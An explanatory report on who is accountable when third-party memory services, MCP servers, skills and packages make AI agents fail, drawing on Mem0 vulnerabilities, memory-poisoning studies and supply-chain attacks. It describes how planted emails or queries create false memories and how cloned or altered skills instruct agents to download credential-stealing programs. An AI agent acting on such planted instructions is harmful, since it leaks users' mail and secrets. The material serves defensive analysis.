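# Accountability for third-party memory services and plugins in AI agents

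## What memory services and plugins do inside an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools and stored state, so that it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The agent developer is the company that offers the agent under its own name. It assembles the agent largely from parts that other companies make, often taking the model from one supplier and further parts from others. One such part is a memory service, which stores what the agent should remember between sessions and returns it later. Another is a plugin, a third-party add-on that gives the agent a new ability, such as looking up an order. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work, for its own purposes or for its customers.

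If an agent refunds the wrong person, the fault may lie in any of these parts, and whoever lost the money will probably know of only the deployer. Working out who should be held accountable first requires knowing what each part does.

### One request from start to finish

A language model retains nothing between calls, so the text it receives must include anything it should take into account about a customer. The agent's control software, the ordinary program around the model, assembles that text for each call.

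*Save and retrieve insights*, a guide to the memory service sold by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives the example of a customer who tells a support agent that order 12345 arrived damaged. Suppose the same customer writes again the next day to ask for a refund.

1. The control software searches the memory service for records about this customer. AWS's sample search asks for up to five matches and returns one, which states that the package for order 12345 arrived damaged.
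2. The control software puts that record into the prompt beside the new message and calls the model.
3. The model produces a structured request to use a tool, here an order lookup. The model runs nothing itself. The control software checks the request against its permission rules and passes it to the plugin, which queries the shop's order system.
4. The control software adds the plugin's answer to the prompt and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces a reply instead of another tool request.
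5. The control software sends the new conversation to the memory service, which turns it into fresh records in the background. In AWS's service this can take a minute or more, so a customer who writes back at once may reach an agent without the latest records.

Other designs leave the memory search to the model. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a feature for developers who build on its Claude models, the model requests a listing of a memory directory and then the files it needs, and the developer's application fetches them. Anthropic's interface automatically adds an instruction to view the directory before doing anything else, so the model reads old text early in every session. Memory is meant to work this way, but this also makes it attractive for memory poisoning, the planting of false or hostile content for an agent to act on later.

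### Inside the memory service

Mem0, a memory provider, documents how it turns conversations into stored records. After an exchange, the agent developer's code sends the messages to Mem0 with a single call. The service looks up related records it already holds. A language model then extracts facts, preferences and decisions from the messages, so that "I prefer aisle seats" becomes "User prefers aisle seats". The service drops redundant facts and converts each remaining one into an embedding, a list of numbers that lets software find texts with similar meanings. If the developer has configured it to, the service also links the people, places and organisations that different records mention. It stores the facts in an ordinary database and the embeddings in a separate one built for similarity search.

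By default, the stored record is a model's paraphrase of what someone said, and paraphrases lose information. Mem0 gives the example of a user who mentions that "he" has turned five. Without the earlier message that named the pet, the service can only store that the user's male pet turned 5. Developers can switch the extraction off and store raw messages, but this produces duplicates. A model may also have inferred the labels on a record. In June 2026, AWS announced in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports strictly consistent metadata for long-term memory* that developers could attach label values that pass through extraction unchanged. Until then, a model had inferred all of them. An investigator who filters records by such a label needs to know whether a developer supplied its value or a model inferred it.

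Contradictions are harder to handle. In an earlier design, Mem0 used a second model to compare new information with old and choose whether to add, update or delete. The current pipeline only adds. If a user says "I moved from Austin to Seattle", the service can store the move and leave the older record unchanged, and the developer's application has to call an update or delete function to correct the older record. This design is better for reconstructing an incident because the old record survives. It can be a drawback for the running agent, because both cities are now in the store and the ranking determines which one reaches the model. Expired records also stay in the store. They no longer appear in searches, but anyone who has a record's identifier can still fetch it.

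Mem0 can rank records against a query by combining similarity of meaning, matching words, and a boost for records about the same person or thing. The developer's application then picks which of the returned records go into the prompt. The application also supplies the search filters, such as a user identifier, which Mem0 tells developers to include in every search so that different users' memories do not mix. So if one customer's details appear in another's conversation, the cause may be a missing filter in the agent developer's code rather than a defect in the memory service.

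### Where the memory runs

Mem0 offers this pipeline as a hosted service, Mem0 Platform, and as an open-source package that developers run themselves. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory, the AWS product in the shop example, is hosted. The provider of a hosted service operates the databases and the extraction, but the agent developer still has some control. AWS's *Use long-term memory* guide, for instance, describes "strategies" that the developer chooses to define what kinds of information the service extracts. A developer who runs the open-source package chooses and operates the databases, and the provider influences the system mostly through the code it released.

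A provider that hosts a memory service can change how the service writes records without any change to the agent developer's code. For example, Mem0's platform now reads earlier messages for context by default. Developers once had to request this with a version argument, which now has no effect.

Memory can also come built into the agent platform. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes file stores that several agents can share under different access rights. For example, one store may be read-only for everybody and another writable for a single user. Anthropic's memory tool is only partly built in. Anthropic defines the commands for reading and editing files, while the developer supplies the storage and is responsible for removing sensitive data and deleting stale files. Supermemory's *Claude Memory Tool* guide shows how developers can use that company's service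 as the storage, so that a feature that looks like part of Claude keeps its data with a third company.

### Plugins and the permissions they get

Many plugins connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI applications to outside tools and data. The project reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An MCP server is a program that offers an agent tools (functions the model can call), resources (data) and prompts (ready-made templates). The host is the application that contains the control software, and it opens a separate connection to each server. Under MCP's design principles, the full conversation stays with the host, and a server should receive only the information it needs.

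*Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) explains how the host handles a tool call. The host reads the model's output, turns any tool request into a protocol message, and seeks approval from the user or a policy before passing the message on. The paper describes human approval at this step as the primary defence and often the only one. The Model Context Protocol specification requires hosts to obtain consent before invoking any tool, because tools amount to arbitrary code execution. According to the specification, the protocol itself cannot enforce this requirement.

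What a server can access depends on where it runs. A remote server works with the data and credentials it receives. A local server is a program on the user's machine, and Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* calls for a warning that it runs with the same privileges as the application connecting to it. The principle that servers should receive only the information they need covers protocol messages, but a local server can open the user's files directly unless something confines it.

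A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) explains that the agent loads only each skill's name and description at startup. It adds the full instructions to the prompt when the model judges the skill relevant, and loads other files as needed. The model can also run a bundled script without reading it. A skill needs no permissions of its own because it steers an agent that already has them. The skill specification includes a field for the tools a skill may use, but the field is marked as experimental and support for it may vary between agents (Willison, 2025). OpenClaw, an agent whose users install skills through a catalogue called ClawHub, advises in its documentation: "Treat third-party skills as untrusted code."

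In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, "plugin" has the narrower meaning of a bundle that may contain skills, MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points). According to Anthropic, the servers in a bundle start automatically once the user enables it. Kapner (2026) warns in *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* that installation gives third-party code full access to the terminal, local files and environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and keys. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it edits files or runs most commands. In auto mode, the usual starting mode in a terminal, a second model reviews actions in the user's place. But these modes govern what the model does, not what a plugin's own server process does once it is running. Anthropic also acknowledges that a shell command, once the user approves it, can write anywhere the user's account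 can.

A listing in a marketplace or registry is decent evidence of who published a plugin or server, but weak evidence that it is safe. Users find plugins through marketplaces, which anyone can create, according to Anthropic's *Customize Claude Code with plugins*. MCP servers have an official registry, which holds descriptions and pointers to code hosted elsewhere. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the registry verifies that a publisher controls the GitHub account or web domain in the server's name, but leaves code scanning to the sites that host the packages and to downstream marketplaces. Under Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, the maintainers remove malware and spam but leave up servers with security vulnerabilities, and users should assume "minimal-to-no moderation". Anthropic reviews entries for its own directory against listing criteria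 but does not security-audit any MCP server.

A plugin's code can also change after it is listed. According to Anthropic, Claude Code by default updates plugins automatically if they come from most of Anthropic's official marketplaces, but leaves automatic updates off for third-party marketplaces. With automatic updates on, a user who read the code before installing a plugin may be running different code a week later.

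### Who can see and change what

| Party | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Prompts and outputs that pass through its interface | The model, and any instructions its interface adds |
| Agent developer | The full prompt, the records in it and the plugin calls | Which parts go in, which records reach the model, which actions need approval |
| Memory provider | If hosted: the conversations it receives and the records. If self-hosted: little or nothing | How its software extracts, stores and ranks records |
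| Plugin author | What each call carries; with local code, potentially whatever the user's account can read | The plugin's code or instructions, by an update or, on a remote server, at any time |
| Marketplace | The listing and the publisher's account | Whether the listing stays up, and what checks it must pass |
| Deployer | Its own data, and the logs that the agent developer provides | Permission rules, permitted plugins, the data it feeds in |
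| User | Replies and approval prompts | What they tell the agent, what they approve, sometimes what they install |

One company may hold several of these roles. With Claude Code, Anthropic develops the model, the agent and a marketplace. It also provides memory to the agents that other companies run on its platform.

Neither the plugin author nor the memory provider sees the whole path from a stored memory to an action. The author of a refund plugin sees a call to refund order 12345 but not the memory record behind it, because under MCP the conversation stays with the host. A hosted memory provider knows which records it returned but not which of them the model read, because the agent developer's application made that selection. Only the agent developer is well placed to connect the memory record to the refund call, and only if it kept logs.

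### Explaining, correcting and paying

"Accountability" covers three obligations. Someone has to explain which record the model read, who or what wrote it, which version of the plugin acted and who approved the action. Someone also has to correct the problem, by removing the false record or disabling the plugin wherever else it runs, and someone has to pay for the loss.

Responsibility for explaining an error, correcting it and paying for it can fall on different parties. Suppose a shop's agent refunds a stranger because of a false memory record. The memory provider may hold the record's history, only the agent developer may be able to delete it, and the customer will want the money from the shop. Anthropic's built-in memory helps explain errors through an audit log that shows which agent and session a memory came from, and it helps correct them by letting developers return to an earlier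 version. Developers can also redact content from the history, which protects privacy but may destroy evidence. None of these functions determines who pays. *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions* (Frazier and Joseph, 2025) asks, but does not answer, how a user would learn of an entry that someone else had added, let alone correct it, and who is liable if an agent corrupts information while passing memories to a competitor's agent.

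Assigning responsibility for such a part means deciding who should answer for it, in each of these senses, and which disclosure practices carry over from ordinary software. Software suppliers can already provide bills of materials, which list a product's components and versions, and attestations, which are signed statements about how they built or tested a component. The AAIF, the foundation that houses the MCP specification, calls memory "executable influence" and compares it to a software supply chain, with producers, versions, dependencies and consumers. The comparison fits memory software well but is harder to apply to the stored records. A reviewer can refer to a package release by its version number, but a memory store can change with every conversation without anyone issuing a release.

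## How a memory service can make an agent fail

Suppose the false memory record that led to the shop's refund named a stranger as the buyer of order 12345. Who is at fault depends on how the record got into the memory store and on what the agent developer let the agent do with it. Such a failure can start in four ways, and different people could have prevented each one.

| Origin of the failure | How the stranger gets the refund | Who could have prevented it |
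|---|---|---|
| Weak security in the provider's software | An outsider writes a false record straight into the store | The memory provider, and whoever runs the server |
| Hostile content that the service stores as fact | Someone emails the shop a false claim, and the service remembers it | The memory provider, by screening; the agent developer, by choosing what text to send to memory |
| Ordinary malfunction | The service confuses two customers, or a search returns the wrong customer's record | Usually the memory provider |
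| Misuse by the agent developer | The agent treats a remembered request for a refund as permission to pay it | The agent developer |

One incident can have several of these origins. For example, a false claim in an email does little damage unless the developer also lets the agent act on it without a check.

### Weak security in the provider's software

Between May and July 2026, public databases listed a series of flaws in Mem0's software, each with a CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly known vulnerability. The flaws below are in software that customers run themselves, and none of the records mentions Mem0 Platform, the company's hosted service. That is only weak evidence that the hosted service is safer, because a company can repair a service it runs without asking customers to install anything. The records also don't show that Mem0 is worse than its competitors, since its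 code is open and outsiders can search it for flaws.

Version 1.0.0 of Mem0's server carried out commands without checking who had sent them, according to six vulnerability records from 12 May, CVE-2026-31240 to CVE-2026-31245. NVD's *CVE-2026-31240 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, reports that anyone who could reach the server over a network could overwrite or delete any memory. OSV's *CVE-2026-31245* (2026) describes the same gap for creating memories, which let an outsider plant a false one without contacting the agent. MITRE's *CVE-2026-31242* (2026) reports that a single request could delete the memories of every user. The other three records, OSV's *CVE-2026-31241* (2026), CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-31243* and OSV's *CVE-2026-31244* (2026), cover narrower deletions and resets.

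Only people who already had an API key, the secret string that identifies a program to the server, could exploit CVE-2026-49948. OSV's *CVE-2026-49948* (2026) explains that any key holder could change the settings for everyone and send all of the server's model traffic to their own machine. The change survived restarts. An attacker could have read what users told the agent and, because a model also writes the memory records, could presumably have decided what those records contained.

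CVE-2026-59705 is a flaw in OpenMemory, a separate component of Mem0's software. VulnCheck's *mem0* (2026), the official record, describes an interface that let anyone read, write or delete any user's memories without logging in, or pause the service for all users. *CVE-2026-59706* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a related flaw that exposed customers' keys for model providers such as OpenAI in plain text.

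The severity scores below run from 0 to 10. The score for CVE-2026-31240 comes from INCIBE's *CVE-2026-31240* (2026), and the others are in the records already named.

| Flaw | Affected software | What an attacker could do | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-31240 | Server 1.0.0 | Overwrite or delete any record | 7.5, high |
| CVE-2026-31241 | Server 1.0.0 | Delete a chosen user's memories | 6.5, medium |
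| CVE-2026-31242 | Server 1.0.0 | Delete the whole memory table | 9.1, critical |
| CVE-2026-31243 | Server 1.0.0 | Reset and re-create the table | 6.5, medium |
| CVE-2026-31244 | Server 1.0.0 | Delete single records | 6.5, medium |
| CVE-2026-31245 | Server 1.0.0 | Create false records | 5.3, medium |
| CVE-2026-49948 | Self-hosted server through 0.2.8 | Redirect all model traffic | 8.6, high |
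| CVE-2026-59705 | OpenMemory before code change a3154d5 | Read, write or delete any user's memories | 9.3, critical |

The scores in the table rate damage to the flawed system itself, so an insurer or buyer should not read them as a ranking of danger to an agent's users. Creating false records has the lowest score because one extra record hardly harms a database. But a false record about a refund can stay in the store unnoticed until the agent acts on it, whereas people soon notice when an agent has forgotten everything.

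CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, adds a note on exploitation to many CVE records. Its entry for CVE-2026-31242 is "none", and Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-31241* (2026) and *CVE-2026-31245* show the same entry for those two flaws. The entry for CVE-2026-59705 is "poc" (proof of concept), and Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-49948* (2026) shows the same for that flaw. "Poc" means that a way to exploit the flaw is publicly known, but not that an attack has been recorded. The security vendor IONIX refers to "ongoing exploitation attempts" against OpenMemory in its *Frequently Asked Questions* but gives no evidence of them.

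Mem0 repaired CVE-2026-49948 four days before the record appeared on 9 June, when the developer kartik-mem0 (2026) merged *fix(server): harden self-hosted server* into the public code. The repair lets only administrators change the model settings or delete memories in bulk, but anyone with a valid key can still read a user's memories by supplying that user's identifier. Agent developers therefore have to control who gets a key. The same update removed a default password from the setup files and replaced a database package that had gone unpatched for more than two years, an example of how a supplier's neglect can affect a memory provider's customers.

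Customers may struggle to tell whether they have a particular fix. The description of CVE-2026-49948 covers versions through 0.2.8, but OSV's list of affected versions runs to 2.0.7. For CVE-2026-31241, Kodem's *CVE-2026-31241* lists no fixed version, while Mend.io's *CVE-2026-31241* (2026) lists only versions before 1.0.7 as affected. Asking which code change an installation contains is therefore more reliable than checking its version number. For OpenMemory, change a3154d5 fixes the vulnerability, but according to IONIX, the maintainer stated on 6 July 2026 that Mem0 had discontinued the component, so anyone still running it can expect no fixes for future flaws.

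Default settings also affect who should answer for a break-in. According to Mem0's setup guide, earlier self-hosted builds allowed open access if the operator left the administrator key empty. The current build requires a login unless the operator turns that requirement off. The guide says never to do this in production, and the server logs a warning at every start while the requirement is off. An operator who ignored this warning and suffered a break-in has a much weaker complaint against the provider than one who was using the provider's unsafe default on an old build.

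### Hostile content that the service stores as fact

If a memory service stores whatever arrives in ordinary messages, an attacker can exploit it without finding a flaw in the server. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested this on personal assistants that read a user's email, using five agent designs and four language models. Their attacker could send messages but had no access to the agent, its memory store or the user's account. On average, the agents stored about 98% of the planted content, and about 60% later changed what the agents did. In their main example, the attacker sends an email claiming that a colleague's address has changed. The agent stores the new address and, when the user later asks it to write to that colleague, sends the message to the attacker.

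The attacker can also be another user of the same agent. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) introduced one such attack, MINJA, which works through ordinary questions. According to Sunil, Sinha and colleagues in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), MINJA got false records into memory more than 95% of the time and usually succeeded in more than 70% of attempts, but under idealised conditions. They repeated the attack on an agent that answers questions about hospital records and shares one memory among all staff. They planted a record stating that one patient's data had moved to another patient's number, so a later question about the first patient could return the second patient's data.

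With an empty memory, this succeeded in 62% of attempts with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama 3.1 8B. Once the memory held six ordinary records, the success rates fell to below 7% and zero, respectively. They rose to 38% and 27% when the agent retrieved ten records for each question instead of three. The agent's developer often chooses how many records to retrieve, and so controls part of the risk even when the provider's service stored the false record.

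Sunil and colleagues may be too hopeful in expecting real hospital systems, with millions of records, to be much harder to poison. They tested a single pair of patients, and two of the six ordinary records were correct queries about the patient under attack. A history of relevant, correct records seems to have protected that patient, and a shop's new customer has no such history. Both models were also small and have since been replaced by stronger ones, so we can infer little about current agents from the exact rates.

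Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InjecMEM*, allowed their attacker just one message. They planted a record that would make the agent give a preset answer whenever a user later asked about a chosen subject, such as health. They ran most tests on MemoryOS, a memory system from academic research:

- The planted record reached the model's prompt in 46.5% of later questions on the subject.
- When it did, the model gave the preset answer 76.6% of the time.
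- The attack therefore succeeded in 35.6% of questions overall. On MemGPT, an older agent framework, it succeeded in 18.1%.

The attack weakened as other memories accumulated. The record reached the prompt for 61.4% of the first questions after planting, but for an average of only 35.4% over the first fifty.

These results assume an attacker with no access to the memory store but full access to the inner workings of the agent's language model. That access is realistic only where the developer uses an openly available model. A message tuned to one Qwen model failed every time on a smaller and a larger Qwen model, although tuning it on two models together made it succeed on the larger one in 64% of the cases where the prompt contained the record. The attack also targets services that keep the original wording, so Mem0's default paraphrasing might well break it. Paraphrasing would help less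 against a plain falsehood, such as the colleague's changed address, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the falsehood.

### How far defences lower the risk

*MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark of ten agents, found that poisoned memories pushed 55% to 67% of responses towards the attacker's target when the agents had no defence. Removing suspicious content from memory reduced this to 27% overall, and to between 8% and 37% across the benchmark's three levels. Poison that arrived through a tool's output or from another agent worked more often than poison that a user typed. A developer who screens only what users type therefore misses the more effective attacks, including those in text that plugins return.

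Torres and colleagues report that their own defence sharply reduced the success of their attack while keeping the agents useful. The defence limits what the agent may save and checks records again when the agent retrieves them.

Screening can also fail badly, either by rejecting harmless memories or by accepting poisoned ones. Sunil and colleagues used a language model to help score how trustworthy each new memory was. With GPT-4o-mini, the filter rejected all 23 candidate records, including harmless ones, so the agent stored nothing. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates and gave each a perfect score, but 54 of those 82 were poisoned. A later check against the same scores would have let them all through. These scores mostly reflected how confident the model was, so if a provider cites a high trust score after an incident, a judge should ask how it was calculated.

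Providers also have a commercial reason for weak screening. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that writing and retrieving memories eagerly helps agents with long tasks but gives attackers more openings. The paper also found that existing defences against prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text that a model reads) only partly cover memory poisoning. A provider that advertises how much its service remembers has therefore chosen some of this risk, even if an outsider wrote the false record.

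### Ordinary malfunction

A service can also store false information without being attacked. Suppose a customer writes, "Refund me only if the replacement can't arrive by Friday." If the extraction model stores only "User wants a refund," it drops the condition. Records also become outdated, as with the customer whose old and new cities both stay in Mem0's store.

Most tests of memory systems check only the agent's final answer. When that answer is wrong, testers can't tell whether the service stored the wrong fact, failed to update an old one, or returned the right record to a model that misread it. *HaluMem* (2025) scores extraction, updating and question answering separately. Its tests of several memory systems found persistent weaknesses in the completeness and accuracy of stored memories, in updating, and in question answering.

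Scoring each step separately helps assign responsibility because different companies may control the steps. The memory provider usually supplies the extraction. The provider and the developer may share responsibility for updating, as they do with Mem0. The final answer depends on the developer's choice of model and prompt. But a benchmark gives only averages, so an investigator needs the logs of the particular incident to know which step failed.

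Bug fixes give a more concrete picture. Releasebot's *mem0 Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the company's announcements, includes several repairs from 25 September 2026 to the software that developers build into their applications:

- Mem0 could report a memory as saved although the database had rejected it. The repaired version enters only accepted records in the history, which suggests that earlier histories could list memories that never existed.
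- With one outside database, Turbopuffer, searches silently ignored most kinds of filter and returned unfiltered results.
- With the same database and one setting, the software could rank search results in the wrong order.

The filter bug could give an agent developer other customers' records even if the developer had written the correct search filter. The error was in Mem0's connection to the database, so the database company may have done nothing wrong. An investigator has to check the version of the memory software as well as the developer's code.

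Memory can also fail because the agent doesn't search it. On 23 September, Mem0 changed the instructions in several of its plugins for coding agents. Previously, the agent was supposed to search memory before answering anything that might depend on earlier context. Now it is supposed to search in fewer situations, such as before repeating an investigation. This should reduce needless searches. But if an agent then overlooks a stored rule, the cause may be a small wording change in a plugin update, and inspecting the memory store won't reveal it.

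### Misuse by the agent developer

A memory record shows at most that someone once told the agent something. Developers should not let the agent treat it as proof or permission. The shop's agent can reasonably use the record about the damaged package to write a sympathetic reply. Before the shop pays a refund, the control software should check the buyer and the amount in the order system, and check the shop's current rules for who can approve the refund.

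The same check would have stopped two of the attacks above. An agent that looked up the colleague's address in the company directory would not have sent mail to the attacker. For the hospital agent, Sunil and colleagues suggest comparing any claim that a patient's number has changed with a database that the agent cannot alter. Both cases have a more reliable source, but only the developer can require the agent to check it. Human approval is a weaker safeguard. An employee who sees a request to refund order 12345 may approve it without knowing that it is based on a remembered email, unless the developer also displays the record.

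The developer has a fair defence if the memory service returned a claim from an email as fact, without showing that a stranger wrote it. Labelling memories by source would help developers tell such claims from facts. But a missing label does not excuse a developer who lets any remembered text authorise a payment, because even a correctly labelled memory can be out of date.

### Why delay makes tracing hard

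None of these flaw records and studies documents an actual loss that anyone traced to a memory provider, but the security flaws, software bugs and experiments they describe show that such harm is possible. A real case would be hard to prove, largely because the harm can come long after the memory is written. O'Flaherty (2026), in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, quotes David Kasabji of the security company Conscia, who describes an agent acting on a false fact weeks later, in a conversation the attacker has no part in. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* gives a scenario from the security company Forcepoint in which an assistant reads hidden text on a web page that names a travel firm as the official emergency booking provider. A month later the user's flight is cancelled, and the assistant recommends that firm.

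By then, much of the evidence may be gone. The owner of the web page may have removed the text, and the developer of a compromised plugin may have repaired it, although Tian and colleagues point out that the false record keeps working after the repair. A hosted provider may have changed how it extracts or ranks memories, and the store will hold new records that affect what a search returns. In Tian and colleagues' main tests, the planted record produced the preset answer only about a third of the time, so an investigator who repeats the original request may well get a normal reply.

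The investigator therefore needs logs from both the day the service stored the record and the day of the harm. On self-hosted servers, the older log may not exist. Mem0 lists a table of request logs as an addition in the same release that turned logins on by default. Someone who ran an earlier version without separate logging may not be able to tell whether the agent or an intruder wrote a false record. They may therefore not know whether to blame the server's security or the way the agent handled its messages.

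## What compromised plugins and packages have shown

The evidence against memory services consists mostly of flaws and experiments, but plugins and the shared code packages they depend on have been used in real attacks. In three attacks since September 2025, and in one harmless test, somebody turned a component that people already trusted against them. Much of the evidence comes from companies that sell protection against such attacks. Outsiders can usually check these companies' descriptions of the code, but not their counts of victims.

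### One added line in postmark-mcp

Postmark is a service that businesses use to send email from their software. It publishes the code for an official MCP server that lets agents send email too. Another developer copied that code and released it under the same name, postmark-mcp, on npm, the main public catalogue of JavaScript packages.

Koi, the security company that exposed the attack in September 2025, reports that the first 15 versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address on a domain that Koi links to the developer. The model had no way to detect this, because it called the tool to send an email and received confirmation that the email had been sent.

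Anyone who compared the npm package with Postmark's own code would have found the extra line, and a company that searched its email logs would have found the extra recipient. In the end, Koi's monitoring software flagged the change. Koi sells that software and promotes it at the end of its report, but anyone who kept a copy of the package can check that the line is there.

Koi's estimate that the attacker received 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day is much weaker, because only one of its inputs, 1,500 downloads a week, was measured. Koi assumed that 20% of those downloads were in active use, that each of these represented one organisation, and that each of the resulting 300 organisations sent 10 to 50 emails a day. If 5% had been in use, the estimate would be 750 to 3,750 emails a day. Downloads are also a poor measure of users, because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly.

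The package was downloaded 1,643 times in total, little more than a week's worth at the weekly rate Koi reports. The months of unnoticed copying that Koi warns about therefore seem unlikely. Koi gives no release date for version 1.0.16, so its report does not establish how long the copying lasted.

Koi does not name any victims. The developer, who had published under his real name, did not answer Koi's questions and deleted the package from npm. The deletion stopped new installations, but existing copies kept sending emails to the outside address. Koi reported the package to npm, but it mentions no prosecution, lawsuit or compensation in its account, which it wrote while the copying was still going on.

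Koi stresses that the developer had a real name and a long list of legitimate projects. Earlier attacks on ordinary software had already shown how little such a record guarantees. In 2018, the volunteer behind event-stream, an npm package with well over a million downloads a week, handed it to a stranger who had offered to help. The newcomer added a dependency on another package, which contained hidden code for stealing bitcoin from users of one digital wallet. In 2024, a Microsoft engineer found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool used across Linux systems, after noticing that remote logins took about half a second too long. A contributor known as Jia Tan had spent more than two years earning the right to publish the tool's releases. In both cases, the release would have passed a check that it came from an authorised maintainer.

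### A test skill that changed after its checks

In June 2026, the security firm AIR tested whether it could get a skill approved and then change what the skill did. AIR wrote a skill called brand-landingpage, which offered to build web pages with Google's design tool Stitch (The Hacker News, 2026). The skill contained no harmful code, but for setup it sent the agent to documentation on stitch-design.ai, a domain that belonged to AIR, not Google.

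AIR then made the skill look trustworthy. It submitted the skill to a collection of 156 skills on GitHub, the code-hosting site. The collection had about 36,000 stars, which GitHub users give as public bookmarks. Its maintainers accepted the skill after a few days, so the skill appeared under stars that other people's work had earned. Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA passed it, as did those built into skills.sh, a large skill marketplace. The scanners examined only the files in the package, and the linked page showed the genuine Stitch documentation at the time. An Instagram advertisement brought in marketers, salespeople and designers.

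Once people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page behind the link. The new page told the agent to download and run a script, which sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else. Pinning the skill to its reviewed version would not have protected anyone, because AIR had changed only the page.

The collection's maintainers could have stopped the test by checking who owned the domain. After the switch, the user's best defense was software that monitored what the agent fetched and ran. By design, the attack did no damage, although AIR collected the email addresses of people who presumably did not know they were part of a test.

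AIR says its test reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, attributes the number to AIR, and nobody outside the firm has confirmed it. AIR's counting method was better than Koi's, since each returned address meant that an agent had run the script. But AIR used its account of the test to promote its own skill marketplace, which it was launching at the time.

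Another security company has also found evidence of the weakness itself. The Hacker News reports that Trail of Bits had bypassed ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and the three scanners on skills.sh three weeks earlier. Its researchers pointed out that an attacker can keep adjusting a skill until it passes, whereas the scanner checks a fixed package.

### Cloned skills on a trending list

A month later, a real attacker used the same delay. Paperclip is a popular AI tool that comes with its own set of skills. An account named karli-paperclip copied the whole project, skills included, into a GitHub organisation with a similar name. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, a report from another security company, reconstructs what happened in 2026:

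- **2 July:** the attacker copied the project.
- **5 July:** the copied skills appeared on skills.sh, still identical to the originals.
- **11 July:** the attacker added a malicious setup guide to seven folders. That day the skills were on the marketplace's trending list.
- **13 and 20 July:** the attacker published two malicious packages on PyPI, the main catalogue of Python packages. Outsiders caught the first in under two hours and the second within one.
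- **2 August:** skills.sh and GitHub removed the skills after Zenity reported them.

The malicious skills therefore stayed on the marketplace for about three weeks, whereas outsiders spotted the same attacker's PyPI packages within an hour or two, although both packages recorded downloads until 26 July. The skills may have escaped notice for longer partly because they contained only instructions, while the packages contained a program for stealing passwords, which is what malware researchers look for. The main file of each skill described an ordinary task and included an instruction to open the setup guide if Paperclip needed installing. The guide contained instructions for the agent to download a program from a web address, run it and delete it.

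The command was easy to miss because agents load these extra files only when they need them. The guide also called the attacker's copy the "only supported" way to install Paperclip and warned agents against the genuine package. The downloaded program searched more than 100 possible locations for cloud passwords, access keys and similar secrets.

A careful user could have noticed that the publisher was getpaperclipai rather than paperclipai. Vercel, which owns skills.sh, was better placed to notice because it displayed the skills on its trending list. It could have compared the fast-rising newcomer with the established project whose text the newcomer had copied.

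Zenity's figure of 1.7 million is the total number of installations that skills.sh displayed for the family of skills. Zenity warns that this is not a count of separate users and that it does not know how many people the attack harmed. The skills referred to one another and shared a repository (a project's folder of code), so one user may have added several installations to the count. Some installations date from before 11 July, when the skills were still clean. One skill already showed 2,264 installations three days after the attacker copied the project. Growth that fast casts doubt on the counter, though Zenity does not claim that anyone inflated it.

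Vercel and GitHub's owner, Microsoft, acted within 12 hours of Zenity's message. Zenity identifies the attacker only by account name and reports no arrest or compensation. Removing a listing does not remove installed copies of a skill. Users had to delete those by hand, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. Anyone whose agent ran the program also had to replace every password it might have read.

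### LiteLLM, a package beneath many agents

Users chose to install postmark-mcp and the Paperclip skills, but many users of LiteLLM may never have heard of it, because agent frameworks and MCP servers can include it as a dependency. LiteLLM is an open-source package that gives programs one common way to call models from different companies.

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, confirm both versions, so the evidence for this case does not depend on security vendors. The malware collected cloud passwords, access keys and database passwords, and sent them to a domain that imitated LiteLLM's. Version 1.82.8 also added a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so the malware could run even when no program was using LiteLLM.

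Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, give an unusually frank account of the attack in *Security Townhall Updates*. They currently believe it began when someone compromised Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws, which LiteLLM's build system used without pinning it to a reviewed version. The altered scanner could read the long-lived passwords that LiteLLM used to publish releases, because every step of the build shared one environment. The attackers used those passwords to upload their own versions directly to PyPI. They never changed LiteLLM's public source code, so a customer who reviewed it on GitHub would have found nothing wrong.

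*litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) is an account by FutureSearch, the company that first reported the attack to PyPI. According to the security company Integrity360, FutureSearch noticed the attack because the malware kept starting copies of itself until it crashed a computer. As with XZ, a side effect exposed the attack, and more careful attackers might have stayed hidden for longer. When someone posted a public warning on LiteLLM's GitHub page, the project owner's account closed it as "not planned", and hundreds of bots filled the discussion with spam. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers had very probably taken over the owner's account. Customers therefore can't rely on a supplier's own channels to warn them during an attack.

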